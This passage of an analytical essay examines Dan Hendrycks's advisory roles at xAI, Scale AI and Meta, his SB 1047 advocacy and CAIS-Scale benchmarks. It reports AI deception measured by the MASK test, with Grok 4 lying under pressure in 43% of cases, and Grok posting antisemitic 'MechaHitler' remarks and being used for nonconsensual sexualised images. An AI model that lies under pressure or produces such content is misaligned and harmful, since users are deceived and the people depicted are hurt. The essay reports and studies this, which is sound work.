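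The interests of some influential people were harder to judge. Alexander pointed to Ron Conway, a technology investor who apparently lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom defeat the 2021 recall. But he admitted that Conway had no more invested in AI than many other people, and that Conway might simply have thought the bill would harm innovation.

Fei-Fei Li is a closer comparison to Hendrycks. She argued in *Fortune* that the bill's shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI, although the Assembly privacy committee had explained in June that the requirement applied only to models under the developer's own control. Members of Congress cited her article in a letter opposing the bill. Nancy Pelosi also cited it and called Li one of the world's top AI thinkers. According to a passage Alexander quotes, neither *Fortune* nor the members of Congress mentioned that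 Li had founded a billion-dollar AI startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz.

That startup, World Labs, would have had to comply with SB 1047 only if it trained a model above the bill's thresholds, so Li's financial interest was also indirect. As an academic, she had good reasons to care about open research, just as Hendrycks had good reasons to care about safety. In both cases, the public heard a prominent researcher's views without learning about a relevant business interest. Hendrycks agreed to give up his stake when critics pointed it out. Li, whom Newsom chose as an adviser when he vetoed the bill, does not appear to have done anything similar.

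## Scale AI, Meta and the end of the advisory roles

Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024, about six weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Scale labels training data for AI developers and evaluates finished models. Investors valued the company at about $14 billion at the time. Goldman (2024) noticed the new role on Hendrycks's LinkedIn profile and reported it in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*.

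Hendrycks said that he held no equity in Scale and that the job paid "12x my xAI role", or $12 a year. Many pages give the wrong salary, including a copy of his Wikipedia article, which lists his Scale pay as $1.

Hendrycks said he took the job because he and Scale had been working together for a year on research and model evaluation. That year covered the whole SB 1047 campaign, and the joint projects included the weapons-knowledge test he cited to legislators in July 2024. He was therefore working with a company that sold evaluations while promoting a bill that would require developers to test their models, although he had no formal post there and, by his account, never owned any of it.

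The year of joint research explains Hendrycks's appointment well enough. Goldman suggested that hiring him might also strengthen Scale's links to the incoming Trump administration, because he was close to Musk and Musk had backed Trump. This was her own inference, and Scale did not immediately respond to her request for comment. The company already had a better connection in Michael Kratsios, its managing director, who had been chief technology officer in Trump's first administration. Hendrycks was also an odd choice for building those links, because he had said in June that it might make sense not to ally with Trump if Trump opposed AI safety.

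### What CAIS and Scale made together

The best known of the joint projects is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of about 2,500 very difficult academic questions. Researchers from both CAIS and Scale led the work. The two organisations invited submissions in September 2024 and released the exam the following January. Nearly 1,000 contributors, many of them academics, competed for $500,000 in prizes. The organisers first tried each question on leading AI models and sent it to human reviewers only if the models did badly. At release, the best models answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly.

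Hendrycks told The New York Times that the exam was inspired by a conversation with Musk, who had complained that the questions in an earlier test by Hendrycks were only at undergraduate level. xAI later used the exam, which its own safety adviser had helped create, to promote Grok 4. When Musk presented the model in July 2025, he emphasized its score of about 25% without outside tools, compared with about 22% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

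That looks awkward, but there is no sign that xAI saw the questions early or that the exam favoured its models. Other developers advertised their scores too. Most of the questions are public, so outsiders can check them. FutureHouse, a research nonprofit, did this in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It blamed how the organisers had collected and reviewed questions. This was a serious problem, but it did not obviously help any particular company.

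*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper, was a more political collaboration. Hendrycks wrote it with Alexandr Wang, then Scale's chief executive, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Hendrycks is the first author, but it is unclear who wrote which parts.

"Superintelligence Strategy" centres on "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", an idea deliberately named to echo nuclear deterrence. If one country seemed close to building an AI powerful enough to dominate the others, its rivals would have strong reasons to stop it. They could start with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs, and bomb its data centres if those failed. Since each country would know this, none could expect to win a race for superintelligence safely. The paper argues that a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would be dangerous even for the country that started it. It also calls on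 governments to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to use AI to make their economies and armed forces more competitive.

Scale had a commercial interest in the last of these recommendations. In the same week, it announced a contract to build AI tools for American military planners. But the paper's main argument did not obviously serve Scale's business. In January, Wang had told Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI war". Two months later, he put his name to a paper warning that trying to win outright could provoke an attack. Hendrycks had worried about AI races before he joined xAI, so Wang seems to have moved towards his view on this point.

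In October 2025, CAIS and Scale released the Remote Labor Index, which measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can do. Mantas Mazeika of CAIS was the lead author. The index uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for money, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. AI agents received the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept their work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, a result low enough to suggest that Scale wasn't trying to flatter its customers.

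The partnership raises the same question as Gray Swan, but the case against Hendrycks is weaker. Scale could gain customers from its association with well-known safety tests, and a law requiring more testing could increase demand for its evaluations. But Hendrycks would not share in the profits, and he no longer had a bill to promote by the time he took the post. The Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53.

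CAIS had more to lose than Hendrycks did. It relied on Scale's staff and expertise for some of its most prominent research, and a nonprofit that depends on a company may hesitate to criticise that company or the AI developers who are its customers. CAIS and Scale both put their names on the exam and the index, so readers could take the partnership into account. This was better disclosure than in July 2024, when Hendrycks testified without mentioning Gray Swan. Disclosing the partnership does not show whether CAIS ever softened a criticism for Scale's sake, but there is no evidence that it did.

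### Meta's stake in Scale

In June 2025, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale for a 49% stake, and Wang left to run Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. Scale had presented itself as a neutral supplier to competing AI developers. After the deal, some of the other developers cut back their business with the company.

Hendrycks's unpaid or nearly unpaid roles became harder to reconcile. He was advising both xAI, on safety, and Scale AI, in which xAI's competitor Meta held a very large stake. He also took an advisory role at Meta AI, though it is unclear when it began or what it paid. Wang, who knew Hendrycks well, is the most likely link between him and Meta, but this is a guess.

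Meta was a surprising company for Hendrycks to advise, because it had lobbied against SB 1047 and he had criticised the company by name at the July 2024 hearing. His reasoning may have been the same as it was for xAI.

An adviser who works for several competitors is less likely to be loyal to any one of them, but may learn each one's plans and has to be careful not to reveal them to the others. Nobody appears to have accused Hendrycks of revealing such plans. The Meta role matters little for SB 1047, because Meta bought into Scale nine months after the veto.

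### Safety at xAI

Hendrycks had hoped to make xAI safer by advising it from the inside, and the company's later conduct gives some idea of what his advice achieved.

xAI was one of the companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a framework for managing severe risks. It released a draft in February 2025, just in time for the agreed deadline, but the draft applied only to unspecified future models. xAI promised a revised version within three months and missed that deadline. It published the finished Risk Management Framework on 20 August.

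The framework is the best evidence that Hendrycks had some influence. xAI used the weapons-knowledge test that CAIS had made with Scale, along with tests from other groups, to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It measured dishonesty with MASK, another joint project of CAIS and Scale. MASK first establishes what a model believes, for example by asking it a factual question in neutral terms. It then pressures the model to say something else and counts how often the model contradicts that belief.

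Using such a test commits a company to very little unless it also sets a demanding standard. xAI said it would release a model only if it lied in fewer than half of the MASK test cases. Grok 4 lied in 43%, according to safety results xAI published on the same day as the framework. Hendrycks's centre had supplied the test, but xAI set the limit, and it is not known whether he agreed with it.

By then, xAI had been selling Grok 4 for six weeks. It launched the model on 9 July 2025, a day after the version of Grok on X called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Zvi Mowshowitz treated that episode and xAI's new "AI girlfriend", Ani, as failures by the company in his weekly newsletter, *AI #125*.

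Safety researchers were more troubled that xAI had, according to Fortune (2025), released Grok 4 and its earlier models without disclosing any safety testing. Google and OpenAI had also been late with safety reports, but most leading developers had published at least some information about their most powerful models. xAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether a report existed. Boaz Barak, who worked on safety at OpenAI, called xAI's approach "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Both men worked for competitors, but they were right that xAI had not disclosed any safety testing.

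Hendrycks replied on X that it was false to say xAI had not tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He did not publish the results, which were probably not his to release. The report xAI issued in August supports him in that the company did have test results, but it does not show how thorough the testing was before the launch.

His reply was in tension with his case for SB 1047. A year earlier, he had told legislators that they could not rely on companies' voluntary promises, but now he was asking the public to take an adviser's word that xAI had done tests it would not show anyone. The episode supported the case for the bill more than the case for advising companies from the inside. If Newsom had signed the bill, xAI would probably have had to publish a redacted safety protocol before it trained Grok 4, and Hendrycks's assurance would have mattered much less.

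The Future of Life Institute gave both xAI and Meta a D in its July 2025 safety index, below Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In January 2026, regulators in several countries began investigating xAI after people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. Hendrycks works mainly on catastrophic risks and may have had little to do with the image tool, which would show how narrow an adviser's influence can be.

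xAI might have done even less without Hendrycks. He may have prevented some bad decisions that outsiders never heard about, and a new company with few safety staff perhaps needed an adviser more than its rivals did. But he had no authority to demand more, and the only public result he can plausibly take credit for is a framework that used good tests but set weak limits and arrived late.

### Leaving the companies

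In November 2026, Hendrycks said that he no longer advised AI companies because they were too constrained to improve matters much. He came close to admitting that the approach he had described to TIME three years earlier had not worked, or had stopped working. His reason also fits his older view that competition prevents even well-meaning developers from taking enough care.

The announcement seems to have come on Wednesday 18 November. That day, Hendrycks appeared on a panel at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said Hendrycks had stopped advising several AI companies on safety only hours earlier. Barbaro's remark does not establish that every role ended that day. SCAI still described Hendrycks as xAI's safety adviser in April 2025, as did Fortune that July, but the exact dates on which he left xAI, Scale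 and Meta are unclear.

On the panel, he called for an indefinite pause in the largest AI training runs. He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that companies had blocked them for years, so "we're going to need a more blunt intervention". SB 1047 was presumably one of the rules he had in mind. Under his proposal, companies could still sell access to their existing models and would spend the pause making them more reliable and secure. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, would be exempt.

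Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink with Musk, objected that enforcing a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". The pause Hendrycks proposed would have hurt xAI and Meta along with everyone else, so it is hard to see him as a lasting advocate for the companies he had advised, although he had already left them when he proposed it.

Also on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused Anthropic of using "safety branding" while racing to build AI that improves itself. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) said that CAIS had "joined" the coalition behind the statement, but *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of CAIS's newsletter, said that CAIS had led it. The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, the xAI co-founder whose exchange with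 Hendrycks had led to the advisory role there. No prominent critic seems to have made the obvious reply that Hendrycks had advised Anthropic's rivals until that day. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), which reported on the company's split with the safety movement, an Anthropic spokesperson defended the company's record and said it was still trying to create "a race to the top on safety".
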